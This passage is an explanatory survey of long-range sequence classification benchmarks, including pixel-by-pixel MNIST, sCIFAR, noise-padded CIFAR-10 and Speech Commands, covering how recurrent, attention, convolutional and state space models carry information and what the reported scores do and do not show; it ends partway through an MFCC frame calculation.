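# Long-range sequence benchmarks: pixel sequences, Speech Commands and raw waveforms

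## What the benchmarks test and the models they compare

Long-range sequence benchmarks are classification tests for neural networks. Each input is a long sequence of numbers, such as the pixels of a small image in reading order or the samples of a one-second sound recording. The network assigns one label to the whole sequence, such as a digit, a kind of animal or a spoken word. Researchers have used these tests since the mid-2010s to compare network designs, mostly to argue that one design carries information across long distances in a sequence better than another.

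The sequences range from several hundred steps to about 16,000. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, at 28 by 28 pixels, gives 784 steps. A colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset, at 32 by 32, gives 1,024 steps of three values each. One second of speech at the usual sampling rate gives 16,000. The score is nearly always test accuracy, the share of correct labels on examples kept out of training, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level. With equally common classes, guessing gets 50% right for two classes, 10% for ten and about 2.9% for 35. A score of 12% is therefore barely above chance on a ten-word speech task, but about four times chance on a 35-word one.

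The designers of these tasks try to give the network as little help as possible. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) is a suite of six tasks that bars any extra module that would process image patches before the sequence model receives the pixels. Flattening an image into a sequence also separates neighbouring pixels, so in a 32-pixel-wide image, a pixel and the one directly below it end up 32 steps apart.

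### Sequence length and dependency range

Sequence length is the number of steps in one input. Dependency range is the distance between two steps that a model must combine to get the answer, and it can be far shorter than the sequence.

Sequence length alone does not show how long-range a task is. A film review of 4,000 characters, fed in one character at a time, has a sequence length of 4,000. If the phrase "a waste of two hours" is enough to label the review negative wherever it appears, the dependency range is only about 20, and a model that recognises short phrases and pools what it finds across the review would do well. If the review instead opens with a warning that everything after it is ironic, the model has to combine the first line with praise thousands of characters later, and the dependency range is close to the full length.

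Papers in this field have often measured the range of dependencies by the number of time steps. Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015), in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, fed MNIST digits to recurrent networks one pixel at a time, asked for the label only after the last pixel, and called this a huge long-range dependency problem because there are 784 time steps. The number of steps does matter for a network that answers from its final state, since it has to keep whatever it found near the top of the image until the end, even if the useful patterns are small. But this difficulty comes from where the network gives its answer, and a model that averages its outputs over all positions before deciding doesn't have it.

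Some experiments shuffle the pixels of every digit with the same fixed permutation. The input still has 784 steps and the same pixel values. But according to *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio, 2016), shuffling creates many longer dependencies, because much of the structure in the original order is local.

Measuring the range of a real task is harder. Tay and colleagues took their best ordinary Transformer for each task and computed the average distance to the positions it drew on, weighted by how strongly it used each one. They found high values throughout and took this as evidence that the tasks need more than local information. But the measure describes one trained model, and they concede in a footnote that a better model might need only shorter ranges. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the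 Long Range Arena*, later tested this directly with models that could combine only nearby steps, and concluded that most of the performance on the suite comes from short-range dependencies. The clearest exception is the suite's Pathfinder task, in which a model must decide whether a dashed line joins two dots that can lie far apart.

### How each design moves information along the sequence

Four families of model appear in nearly all the comparisons. They differ in how information gets from step 1 to the last step, L, and in how much computation this takes.

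A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers, and updates it at each step from the previous state and the new input. Information from the first step reaches the last only if every update in between preserves it. Because the state's size is fixed, a longer input must be compressed more. Computation grows only in proportion to the input's length, but the updates must run one after another, so parallel hardware helps less.

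Training such a network runs into the vanishing gradient problem. Training sends an error signal, the gradient, backwards from the answer to the earlier steps to determine how each weight should change. In a recurrent network, the signal passes back through the same kind of update at every step and is multiplied each time. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) simplifies this to a single linear unit without input, whose state after t steps is xₜ = x₀wᵗ. After 100 steps, only about 0.00003 of the starting value remains if w = 0.9, while w = 1.1 makes it grow nearly 14,000-fold, which is the opposite problem of exploding gradients. In a full network, w becomes a matrix, and the signal becomes a product of matrices, one per step. If none of them can stretch a vector by more than some factor η below 1, the contribution of an input t steps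 back shrinks at least as fast as ηᵗ. Gradient descent then gets almost no information for finding a long-range rule, even if the network can represent it.

Most remedies hold the multiplier near 1. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997, has memory cells that feed back into themselves with a weight of 1, and learned gates that control what enters and leaves. Le and colleagues initialized the recurrent weight matrix of an ordinary recurrent network to the identity, so that the state stays the same when there is no input. Arjovsky and colleagues required the matrix to be unitary, so that multiplying a vector by it never changes the vector's length.

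*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which replaces the chain of updates with attention layers. For each position, an attention layer computes comparisons with every other position, turns them into weights and takes a weighted average of what the other positions hold. Information can therefore pass from step 1 to step L in one layer, whatever the distance. This requires a comparison for every pair of steps, or about 1 million pairs for 1,024 steps and 256 million for 16,000. Attention needs less computation than recurrence when the sequence has fewer steps than each position has features, which is typical of sentences in machine translation. The paper used 512 features. By its formulas, an attention layer of that width would need roughly 31 times the arithmetic of a recurrent layer to process a 16,000-step recording.

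Attention also does not account for order by itself. The designer adds position codes to the Transformer's input, and the model has to learn to use them to distinguish adjacent pixels from pixels 500 steps apart.

A convolution slides a small set of weights, the kernel, along the sequence and computes each output from the few inputs under it. The receptive field is the stretch of input that can affect one output position. A centred kernel of width 5 reaches two steps to each side, so six such layers reach 12 steps to each side, for a receptive field of 25. It would take about 512 such layers for the first of 1,024 pixels to affect the output at the last. Dilated convolutions space the weights apart, with wider spacing in each successive layer. With kernels of width 2 and spacing that doubles at each layer, ten layers cover 1,024 steps and 14 cover 16,384.

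*CKConv* (Romero, Kuzina and colleagues, 2021) raises two objections to these fixed kernels. The designer has to choose the receptive field in advance, and a dilated kernel skips the inputs that fall in its gaps. Making the kernel as long as the input would require a separate weight for every distance. CKConv instead uses a small neural network to generate the kernel from the distance, so the number of weights doesn't depend on the kernel's length. The paper also distinguishes causal convolutions, which use only the current and earlier steps, from centred ones, which also use later steps. Models in the other families can likewise be causal or bidirectional, and the choice may matter a good deal for classification, where the whole input is available before the model makes a prediction.

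State space models (SSMs) sit between recurrent networks and convolutions. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, introduced the best-known one, S4. Its core is a recurrence with no nonlinear function in it:

xₙ = A xₙ₋₁ + B uₙ  
yₙ = C xₙ

Here uₙ is the input at step n, xₙ the hidden state, yₙ the output, and A, B and C are learned matrices. Because the recurrence is linear, one can write out each output as a weighted sum of inputs. Starting from an empty state at step 0, the third output is

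y₂ = CB u₂ + CAB u₁ + CA²B u₀

and in general the weight on an input k steps back is Kₖ = C Aᵏ B. These weights form a convolution kernel as long as the input itself. The same layer can therefore run as a recurrence, one cheap update per step, or as a single long convolution, which the fast Fourier transform computes for all steps at once in time proportional to L log L. An ordinary recurrent network can't do this, since the nonlinear function between steps blocks the expansion. S4 puts its nonlinear functions between layers instead.

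Computing the kernel is the difficult part. Repeatedly multiplying by A takes on the order of N²L operations for a state of N numbers. The main technical contribution of Gu and colleagues was a form of A that reduces this to roughly N + L, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Family | Route from step 1 to step L | Cost of moving information in one layer (d features per step) | Can training process all steps at once? |
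|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | L − 1 successive updates | L × d² | No |
| Transformer | One direct connection | L² × d | Yes |
| Convolution, kernel width k | About L/k layers, or log L to base k with dilation | k × L × d² | Yes |
| SSM | One kernel of length L, or L − 1 linear updates | About d × L log L, once the kernel is known | Yes |

Even when a route in this table is short, little information may get through. Suppose the state of an SSM is one number and A = 0.999, so the state keeps 99.9% of its value at each step. After 161 steps, the length of a one-second recording after standard preprocessing shortens it, about 85% of the first input's contribution remains. After 1,024 steps, the length of a flattened CIFAR-10 image, 36% remains. After 16,000 steps, the length of the raw recording, about one ten-millionth remains. Keeping 38% over 16,000 steps would require A = 0.99994.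 A real state has many components, some of which can fade quickly, but those that retain information over long distances need multipliers very close to 1.

The gradient depends on the same powers of A, so linearity alone does not prevent vanishing gradients. Gu and colleagues report that the basic SSM performs very poorly in practice. They instead initialize A to the HiPPO matrix, which earlier work had derived so that the state would summarize the whole input history. In a predecessor of S4, replacing a random matrix with this one raised accuracy on pixel-by-pixel MNIST from 60% to 98%.

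Fading can also be an advantage. Miralles-González and colleagues cite 2023 work which found that relatively few free parameters and weights that shrink with distance were sufficient for long kernels to do well on the Long Range Arena. They call this bias towards nearby steps counterintuitive in a model for long-range dependencies. The bias suits a task whose dependencies are short, however, and a high score on such a task may come as much from the bias as from memory.

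### From memory tests to long classification tasks

The first tests of this kind were synthetic tasks designed around the vanishing gradient. In the adding problem, the input is a row of random numbers between 0 and 1 with markers on two of them, one in each half, and the network must output the sum of the marked pair. Always answering 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.167, so a network has to do clearly better than that to show any memory. In the copying task, the network receives ten symbols, then a long run of blanks, then a signal to reproduce the ten symbols in order. The number of blanks sets the dependency range. Arjovsky and colleagues found that an LSTM beat a memoryless strategy only with a delay of about 100 steps, while their unitary network solved the task at 500. On the adding problem with 750 steps, the LSTM's outputs had a correlation of 0.991 with the first marked number.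 It had apparently learned to store that number but not to add the other.

Plain training could fail even on much shorter inputs. Pascanu and colleagues used a task in which one of two symbols appears at the start of a sequence and either symbol appears in the middle, and the network must report which symbol appeared in each position. Ordinary gradient descent failed on sequences longer than 20 steps, and limiting the size of exploding gradients didn't help at those lengths. Adding a penalty that kept the error signal from shrinking let the network succeed every time on sequences of up to 200 steps.

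Pixel-by-pixel digits became a standard test for recurrent networks, alongside the adding problem. They are closer to real data, with natural patterns and a familiar score, but experimenters can't control the dependency range. They can't set how far apart the informative pixels of a handwritten digit are, whereas in a copying task they can lengthen the delay by adding blanks.

The Transformer then removed the long chain of updates by connecting all steps directly, and the obstacle became computation and memory that grew with the square of the input length. When Tay and colleagues lengthened byte-level text inputs from 1,000 to 4,000 bytes, an ordinary Transformer's peak memory rose from 0.85 to 9.48 gigabytes per device, and training slowed from 8.1 steps per second to 1.4. Later software avoids the quadratic memory by recomputing the comparisons between steps as needed, but the arithmetic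 still grows with the square of the length. By 2020 there were many variants of attention that needed less computation or memory, and almost every one came with its own choice of test tasks. The Long Range Arena was an attempt to compare them on the same tasks, with inputs long enough for efficiency to matter and tasks small enough for laboratories without large computing budgets. SSMs entered these comparisons a year later, when Gu and colleagues tested S4 on the arena, on flattened images and on raw speech. Its results made it the model that later designs had to match.

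## Images read one pixel at a time

Flattened images are among the oldest of these benchmarks and are still in wide use. Le and colleagues introduced the first such task, now known as sequential MNIST, in April 2015. They asked which parts of the LSTM's complicated design mattered for learning long-range dependencies, and whether their much simpler identity-initialized network could do as well. Each network had 100 hidden units and read the 784 pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right.

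The simple network labelled 97% of the test digits correctly. Ordinary recurrent networks failed to learn the task, and the LSTM reached only 66%. The LSTM's result surprised Le and colleagues, who noted that they had not tuned it much and that a better-tuned one might do best. That November, Arjovsky and colleagues reported 98.2% for an LSTM, ahead of the 95.1% of their own unitary network. The simple network's result was also hard to reproduce. *Improving performance of recurrent neural network with relu nonlinearity* (2015) reports that the network failed to train with the published settings and learned only with a different optimizer and a learning rate of one millionth. Results in the benchmark's first year therefore depended largely on how well each group had set up its training.

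### What a fixed permutation destroys and what it leaves

Le and colleagues made the task harder by shuffling the pixels, and their network's accuracy fell to about 82%. In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM did better than the unitary network on unshuffled pixels. On shuffled pixels, the unitary network scored 91.4% and the LSTM 88%, even though the unitary network had less than a quarter of the LSTM's parameters.

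The shuffle mostly scatters pixels that were neighbours in the image. In the original order, a pixel's right-hand neighbour is one step away and the pixel below it is 28 steps away. After a random shuffle of the 784 positions, two given pixels are about 262 steps apart on average and have about a 7% chance of being within 28 steps of each other. Edges and strokes no longer form short patterns that a small kernel could detect anywhere in the sequence.

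Shuffling the pixels preserves their values. Because all images share one permutation, step 300 always corresponds to the same spot in the picture, and two pixels that tend to be dark together still do. A plain fully connected network has a separate weight for each of the 784 positions, so the task is the same for it with or without the shuffle. The shuffle can only hurt models whose design depends on the order of the steps.

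Shuffling the pixels can make part of the task easier. Trinh, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Longer-term Dependencies in RNNs with Auxiliary Losses*, trained an LSTM whose error signal could travel back only 300 steps from the answer. On digits in their normal order, it scored 11.3%, barely above chance, while an LSTM with the full signal scored 98.3%. On shuffled digits, the two scored 88.8% and 89.4%. In the normal order, the last 300 steps cover fewer than 11 of the 28 rows, and Trinh and colleagues attribute the failure to the largely uninformative solid pixels near the end. In the shuffled order, the last 300 steps are a random sample of 38% of the image. Shuffling puts related pixels further apart, but it also spreads evidence about the digit through to the last step, so remembering the beginning matters less.

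Whether the task requires long-range memory also depends on how the model produces its answer. In a discussion of the benchmark's limitations, *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) describes a model in which a single SSM layer outputs one value at each of the 784 steps and a linear layer turns all 784 values into ten digit scores. Because the linear layer receives the output from every step, the SSM doesn't have to retain information until the last one.

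### From digits to photographs

Fully training a recurrent network requires storing the hidden state of every step, so memory use grows with the length of the input. To save memory, Trinh and colleagues sent the error signal back through fewer steps and added a second task to keep old information in the hidden state. At a random point in the sequence, a small decoder network takes the current hidden state and reconstructs a stretch of earlier pixels from it. An LSTM trained this way is called an r-LSTM. In a variant called p-LSTM, the decoder predicts the pixels that come next.

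To test the method on harder images, they flattened the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into 1,024 unshuffled steps of three values each, a benchmark now called sCIFAR. An LSTM scored 58.8% when trained with the full error signal and 49.0% when the signal was cut at 300 steps. The r-LSTM scored 72.2% with the full signal and 65.9% with the short one. When the main LSTM received no error signal from the labels and learned only from reconstruction, the system still classified 37.7% of the photographs correctly, against 10% by chance.

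These gains may not all reflect better memory, though that was the method's purpose. Trinh and colleagues compared training and test accuracy over time and found that the extra task helped the network fit the training images mainly at the start. Later, its lead came mostly from regularization, meaning that the network did better on unseen images without a matching advantage on the training images.

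They also tested length more directly by resizing photographs of 120 dog breeds to eight sizes, from 1,600 to 16,384 pixels. The ordinary LSTM was no better than guessing by about 9,000 steps. At the shortest length, a Transformer was almost twice as accurate as the r-LSTM, but it fell behind after about 3,000 steps and was close to guessing by 9,200. The r-LSTM lost almost no accuracy between 12,000 and 16,000 steps. The experiment varied the length while keeping the subject the same, although larger pictures also contain more detail, and it was not meant to reach useful accuracy on dog breeds.

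### The arithmetic of flattening

Number the rows r and the columns c of a 32-by-32 image from 0 to 31. Reading row by row turns pixel (r, c) into step

n = 32r + c

A pixel Δr rows further down and Δc columns further right therefore comes 32Δr + Δc steps later. The pixel to the right is 1 step away, the pixel below is 32, and the diagonal neighbours below are 31 and 33. The top left and bottom right corners are 1,023 steps apart. The last pixel of one row and the first pixel of the next are 1 step apart, although they sit at opposite edges of the picture. At least in Trinh and colleagues' version, nothing in the input marks where a row ends, so the model has to learn the image's width from the data.

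The regular spacing makes this easier than it sounds. Image networks are built largely from small filters that combine a pixel with its eight neighbours. In the flattened sequence, those nine pixels always have the same offsets from the centre:

−33, −32, −31, −1, 0, 1, 31, 32, 33

So a one-dimensional kernel with weights at these nine offsets and zeros everywhere else gives the same output as a 3-by-3 image filter, except at the left and right edges, where it wraps into the adjacent row. A causal model can compute the same output with a delay of 33 steps, using inputs from up to 66 steps back in a sequence of 1,024.

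An SSM can produce such a kernel. In *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) simplified S4 to S4D, in which the matrix A is diagonal, so each component of the state evolves independently. The components are complex numbers, so each contributes a fading wave to the kernel. The wave's weight on an input k steps back is proportional to ρᵏcos(ωk), up to a shift of the wave, where ρ sets how fast it fades and ω how fast it oscillates. With ω = 2π/32, the wave peaks at 0, 32, 64 and 96 steps back, which are the current pixel and the pixels directly above it in the previous three rows. With ρ = 0.98, the peak heights are 1, 0.52, 0.27 and 0.14. Adding waves at multiples of this frequency makes the peaks narrower.

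Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models*, found this pattern in trained models. The S4D kernels learned on sCIFAR had clear peaks at offsets of 32 and were nearly zero beyond the first entries. On the image grid, the peaks fell on the pixels around the current one. The researchers then retrained the model with shorter and shorter kernels, and it kept its original accuracy with only 32 weights per kernel. A kernel of that length reaches 31 steps, so their four-layer model reaches at most 124 steps in either direction, just under four rows. They also removed the SSM from all but the first layers and found that almost all the gain from combining pixels came from the first layer.

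As a check, Solozabal and colleagues shuffled the photographs' 1,024 pixel positions with one fixed permutation and trained the same family of models again. S4's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 65.0%, and three S4D variants fell from 89.9–90.7% to 64.5–65.7%. On digits, a permutation lowers S4's accuracy by less than one point.

The drop of about 25 points has two possible explanations, which the experiment can't separate. S4 and its relatives may be poor at combining distant pixels, and this doesn't show on ordinary sCIFAR because nearby pixels are enough. Or 50,000 training images may be too few to learn which of the scattered positions belong together, however good the model's memory is. In either case, most of the gap between 65% and 91% depends on the neighbourhood structure that flattening preserves, so it is not evidence of memory over 1,000 steps.

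### The record

In the S4 paper, Gu and colleagues collected the published scores on all three tasks. The table shows some of them, in percent. The scores come from separate papers with models of different sizes, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Design | Sequential MNIST | Permuted MNIST | sCIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention | 98.9 | 97.9 | 62.2 |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 98.9 | 95.1 | 63.0 |
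| CKConv | Long convolution | 99.3 | 98.5 | 63.7 |
| r-LSTM | Recurrent, with reconstruction | 98.4 | 95.2 | 72.2 |
| UR-GRU | Recurrent, with modified gates | 99.3 | 96.5 | 74.4 |
| LSSL | SSM, predecessor of S4 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 84.65 |
| S4 | SSM | 99.6 | 98.7 | 91.13 |

By then, accuracy on the digits no longer separated the designs. Nearly every model scored between 95% and slightly above 99%. S4 classified ten more of the 10,000 test images correctly than LSSL with the pixels in normal order, and six fewer with them permuted.

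Scores on sCIFAR spanned 29 points. Before the SSMs, recurrent networks had improved slowly from the low sixties to 74.4%. FlexConv, a successor to CKConv that learns the length of its kernels, reached 80.8%. S4 then passed 91% without extra training tasks or augmented images. It was also far larger than the early networks, with 7.9 million parameters compared with roughly half a million for Trinh and colleagues' Transformer.

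That Transformer's 62.2% on sCIFAR became the standard figure for attention. Trinh and colleagues used an off-the-shelf configuration, with no design changes for images, and included it mainly to see how attention scaled to long inputs. They also tested a version of attention with convolutions, which scored 73.0% on sCIFAR. On permuted digits, which have no local patterns for a convolution to use, it did slightly worse than the plain Transformer, with 97.6% against 97.9%. The two models differed in other ways, and Trinh and colleagues call the comparison unfair, strictly speaking. But the results fit the idea that the plain Transformer was held back on sCIFAR by having no built-in bias toward nearby pixels. It could already reach any pixel in a single layer, and the same kind of model does much better after pretraining on the task's own images.

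*MS-SSM* (2025) still included the 62.2% in its comparison table in December 2025. The same table contains the highest recent sCIFAR score, 93.3%, from a model that splits the sequence into several resolutions with short dilated convolutions and runs a separate SSM on each. The SSMs for the coarser resolutions start with slower fading, so they hold information longer. Two convolutional networks, MultiresNet (2023) and Orchid (2024), follow with 93.1% and 93.0%. Liquid-S4, a variant of S4, has 92.0%, and Mamba, a later SSM whose memory settings depend on the input, has 90.1%.

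The top scores on this list are too close to rank. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 93%, random sampling of the test images alone gives a standard error of about a quarter of a point. Repeated training adds more variation. Over three runs, Solozabal and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.43 points for S4 and 1.69 for one of the S4D variants. The source of the 93.3% is also unclear. The paper credits the convolutions at several resolutions, but the same design scored only 90.3% with S4 layers, less than the 91.1% listed for S4 on its own, and reached 93.3% only with Mamba's type of layer. The gain may come from the combination, but the sCIFAR scores do not show that the convolutions help by themselves.

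In 2026, researchers were still using permuted MNIST and sCIFAR to test the memory of recurrent networks. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Sparse Selective-Update RNNs for Long-Range Sequence Modeling*, gave each unit of a recurrent network a switch that either updates its value or keeps it unchanged, so error signals fade with the number of updates rather than the number of steps. They report better results than existing recurrent networks on both tasks. But by default the switches follow learned combinations of sine waves in the step number and do not depend on the input. In a flattened photograph, a switch with a period of 32 steps would open at the same columns in every row. The design could therefore benefit from the image's regular layout as well as from longer memory.

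### A comparison with an image network

The clearest evidence on what a model needs to do well on sCIFAR comes from the S4 paper, in which Gu and colleagues compared S4 with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 is a standard 18-layer image classifier built from two-dimensional convolutions, and it receives the photograph as a grid instead of a sequence. In the grid, a pixel is one row away from the pixel below it, and opposite corners are only 31 rows and 31 columns apart.

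| | S4, flattened image | ResNet-18, image grid |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.9 million | 11.0 million |
| Accuracy without data augmentation | 91.12% | 89.46% |
| Accuracy with data augmentation | 93.16% | 95.62% |
| Accuracy with the other model's normalization | 90.46% | 79.52% |

Data augmentation here means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the photographs. It added 2.0 points for S4 and 6.2 for ResNet-18, which moved ResNet-18 from 1.7 points behind S4 to 2.5 points ahead. S4 therefore matches a larger image network when neither uses augmentation, but most image classifiers are trained with it, and there reading the image as a grid still has a clear advantage.

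The last row concerns normalization, a step that rescales the values inside a network to keep training stable. Batch normalization, the default in ResNet-18, computes the scale of each feature across a batch of training examples. Layer normalization, the default in S4, computes it across the features of a single example. When Gu and colleagues swapped the two, S4 lost less than a point and ResNet-18 lost about ten. They present this as a sign that S4 is more robust to design choices. It is also a reason to be cautious about the whole comparison, since changing a setting unrelated to memory lowered ResNet-18's score by six times the original gap between the two models.

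ResNet-18 and S4 differ mainly in inductive bias. ResNet-18 has the pixel grid built in, along with the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a useful pattern can appear anywhere in the image. S4 has to learn which steps in the sequence are neighbouring pixels. Its accuracy came close to ResNet-18's, which shows that a general-purpose sequence model can learn the layout from 50,000 examples. This does not show that the task needs long memory, because ResNet-18 gets the same accuracy or better by combining small neighbourhoods layer by layer.

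Gu and colleagues' own experiments with small SSMs support the same conclusion. When the matrix A was trainable, the models eventually fit the training photographs perfectly under every initialization, yet their accuracy on held-out photographs differed by more than 15 points. Models that fail for lack of memory should have trouble with the training photographs too, so the better initialization improved how well the models generalized, not their memory.

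### Variants that are easy to confuse

Several tasks use CIFAR-10 photographs and have similar names, but they differ in how much information each step carries and how far apart neighbouring pixels end up in the sequence.

| Variant | Steps | Values per step | Distance to the pixel below | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sCIFAR | 1,024 | 3 (colour) | 32 steps | Accuracy |
| Permuted sCIFAR | 1,024 | 3 (colour) | About 342 steps on average | Accuracy |
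| LRA Image | 1,024 | 1 (greyscale) | 32 steps | Accuracy |
| Subpixel prediction | 3,072 | 1 (one colour value) | 96 steps | Bits per dimension |
| Column by column | 32 | 96 | Same step | Accuracy |
| Noise-padded CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 96 | 1 step | Accuracy |

sCIFAR and LRA Image are the easiest pair to confuse, since both have 1,024 steps and ten classes. LRA Image discards the colours, and scores on the two are not interchangeable. S4 scores 91.13% on sCIFAR and 88.65% on LRA Image. The usual Transformer figures are 62.2% and 42.44%, but this 20-point difference reflects separate models and training set-ups as well as the missing colour.

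The 3,072-step version gives each of a pixel's three colour values its own step, so colour value k of pixel (r, c), with k from 0 to 2, becomes step 96r + 3c + k. The model usually predicts each value from all the earlier ones instead of classifying the image, and the score is the average number of bits per value, with lower being better. S4's result of 2.85 on this task therefore can't be compared with the classification accuracies.

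*General Self-Prediction Enhancement for Spiking Neurons* (2026) uses the name "sequential CIFAR10" for a task that presents each image one column at a time, in 32 steps. The network, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, processes this input with convolutional layers. Its scores measure something quite different from those of a model that has to process 1,024 separate pixels.

Sequential MNIST has no single reading order. Le and colleagues read the pixels from top left to bottom right, Arjovsky and colleagues read each row from left to right but started at the bottom, and *Context-Selective State Space Models* describes stacking the columns instead of the rows. The order may matter for a network that classifies the digit from its final state, because it determines which part of the digit comes last.

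### Noise-padded CIFAR-10

One variant, noise-padded CIFAR-10, does force a network to hold information for a long time. The model receives the photograph one row at a time, in 32 steps of 96 values (32 pixels with three colour values each). Random noise then fills the remaining 968 of the 1,000 steps before the network gives its answer.

This separates recognizing the picture from remembering the result, two demands that ordinary sCIFAR mixes together. Recognition involves at most 32 steps. The network must then remember the result through 968 further updates, each with 96 random numbers as input. It also has to keep this noise out of its state, since perfect retention is of little use if the state adds up every random input.

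In *ParaRNN*, Cai, Li and colleagues (May 2026) used the task, together with permuted MNIST and sCIFAR, to test whether many tiny recurrent networks can replace one large one. They split the hidden state into independent pairs of units, ran the pairs in parallel and combined their outputs at the end. With linear units, each pair can produce either two simple decays or one fading wave, and they argue that these patterns account for most of what recurrent networks learn. They applied the same split to an LSTM, a gated recurrent unit (GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM) and a Transformer with a recurrent layer. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the original network first and the split version second.

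| Network | Permuted MNIST | sCIFAR | Noise-padded CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 90.31 / 93.93 | 31.80 / 36.37 | Not tested |
| LSTM | 94.20 / 94.10 | 66.35 / 66.40 | 56.71 / 57.07 |
| GRU | 94.44 / 94.67 | 70.61 / 70.06 | 52.90 / 53.40 |
| Transformer with a recurrent layer | 97.87 / 97.90 | 74.01 / 74.06 | 68.85 / 68.91 |

The split barely reduced performance on any of the tasks and helped the plain recurrent network. The GRU leads the LSTM by about four points on sCIFAR but trails it by about four points when the network has to read through the noise first. If both tasks measured the same ability to carry information, the order should stay the same.

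The comparison has some weaknesses. Cai and colleagues left out the plain recurrent network because earlier papers had found it only marginally better than guessing. Those papers had found the same for the ordinary LSTM, so Cai and colleagues gave the LSTM and the GRU a special initialization that sets the gates to forget slowly from the start. The noise-padded task also presents a whole row of pixels at each step, while sCIFAR presents a single pixel. Isolating the effect of the noise would require comparing the results with those of the same network run on the 32 rows alone.

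As with flattened digits, the padding tests memory only in a model that predicts from its last state. Because the noise begins at step 33 in every example, a Transformer with position codes can learn to attend only to the first 32 steps. A model that averages its outputs still has to handle 968 noise inputs, but it doesn't have to carry information across them.

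## Spoken words turned into MFCC features

One second of speech, sampled 16,000 times, is almost 16 times as long as a flattened CIFAR-10 photograph. In 2020, the papers that brought speech into these comparisons started with inputs of only 161 steps. They converted the audio into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a standard description of the frequencies in a sound from moment to moment.

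### A dataset for keyword spotting

The recordings come from a public dataset that Warden introduced in *Speech Commands* (2018). He built it for keyword spotting, the task of detecting one of a few target words in continuous sound, such as "Hey Siri" on a phone. The detector runs on the phone itself, so it must be small and use little power. Most of what the microphone picks up is silence, noise or unrelated talk, so a good detector must reject nearly all of its input as well as tell the target words apart.

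Volunteers recorded themselves in a web browser, mostly on phones and laptops in ordinary rooms. Warden discarded clips that were too quiet, cut the others to their loudest second, and paid crowdworkers to type the word they heard. He removed clips whose typed word didn't match the label. Cutting to the loudest second tends to put the word in the middle, so a model doesn't have to search for it in a longer recording. Warden supplied separate streaming tests for that harder task.

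Version 1 of Speech Commands, from August 2017, has 64,727 clips of 30 words from 1,881 speakers. Version 2, from 2018, has 105,829 clips of 35 words from 2,618 speakers. The core vocabulary is the ten digits and ten commands ("yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go"), with roughly 3,700 to 4,100 clips of each word in version 2. The other words have about half as many clips or fewer. Some, such as "tree", are included because they sound like a target word.

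The download includes lists of the clips reserved for validation and testing. Each file name starts with an identifier for the speaker, and a hash of that identifier, a number computed from its characters by a fixed rule, determines which set the clip belongs to. This keeps all of one person's clips together and keeps clips in the same set from one release to the next. For version 2, *Combination of Time-domain, Frequency-domain, and Cepstral-domain Acoustic Features for Speech Commands Classification* (2022) reports 84,843 training, 9,981 validation and 11,005 test clips.

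The official task has twelve classes: the ten commands, "unknown word" and "silence". The test set has equal numbers of each, so random guessing gets 8.3% right. The "unknown word" class is awkward because its words have only one thing in common, which is that they are not commands. The SpikingJelly software library, for example, gives this label to 20 of the 30 words in version 1, including all the digits. The example model that accompanied version 2 scored 88.2%, and Warden expected better designs to beat it.

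### Ten words and a new split

Kidger, Morrill and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Irregular Time Series*, made a different task from the same recordings. Their model, the neural controlled differential equation (Neural CDE), is a continuous-time relative of the recurrent network. Its hidden state follows a differential equation driven by a smooth curve through the data points, so the observations can be unevenly spaced or incomplete. The speech experiment tested the model on evenly spaced data with no missing observations, where Kidger and colleagues thought more conventional models might do better.

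The experiment used the ten commands without the "unknown" and "silence" classes. This removed the rejection problem that the dataset was built around and left a balanced ten-word classification task with a chance accuracy of 10%. The experiment used 34,975 clips, although version 2 of the dataset has 38,546 clips of these words. The difference is probably due to the exclusion of recordings shorter than one second, since every series in the experiment has exactly 16,000 samples.

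They also made their own split, with 70% of the clips for training and 15% each for validation and testing. *Efficient State Space Model via Fast Tensor Convolution and Block Diagonalization* (2024) gives the sizes as 24,482, 5,246 and 5,247, though it lists them under the 35-word dataset. Kidger and colleagues don't mention keeping each speaker's clips in the same set. There are about 13 of these clips per speaker, so a random split would leave nearly every test speaker with clips in the training set too. A model could then benefit from having learned a speaker's voice or microphone, which the official split prevents.

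The Neural CDE averaged 89.8% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The strongest baseline, a gated recurrent network with a differential equation between observations (ODE-RNN), averaged 65.9% with a standard deviation of 35.6 points. It sometimes failed to train, as did two other recurrent baselines, and adjusting the optimizer didn't fix this. But the best runs of all three matched the Neural CDE, which Kidger and colleagues took as a sign that every approach can be made to work on regularly spaced data. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how reliably the models train than of which ones can represent the answer.

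Later papers on long sequences adopted the ten-word subset. Gu and colleagues eventually named it SC10 to distinguish it from the full 35-word set, which they had moved to. They call the full set SC, but Romero and colleagues had used that name for the ten-word MFCC version, so SC35 is a clearer name for it.

### From 16,000 samples to 161 frames

The MFCC computation first cuts the recording into short overlapping frames. In Kidger and colleagues' settings, a frame has 200 samples, or 12.5 milliseconds, and each frame starts 100 samples after the previous one. A Hann window, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back, scales the samples so that the cut edges don't act like sudden jumps in the sound. Fitting these frames inside 16,000 samples gives

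(16,000 − 200) / 100 + 1 = 159

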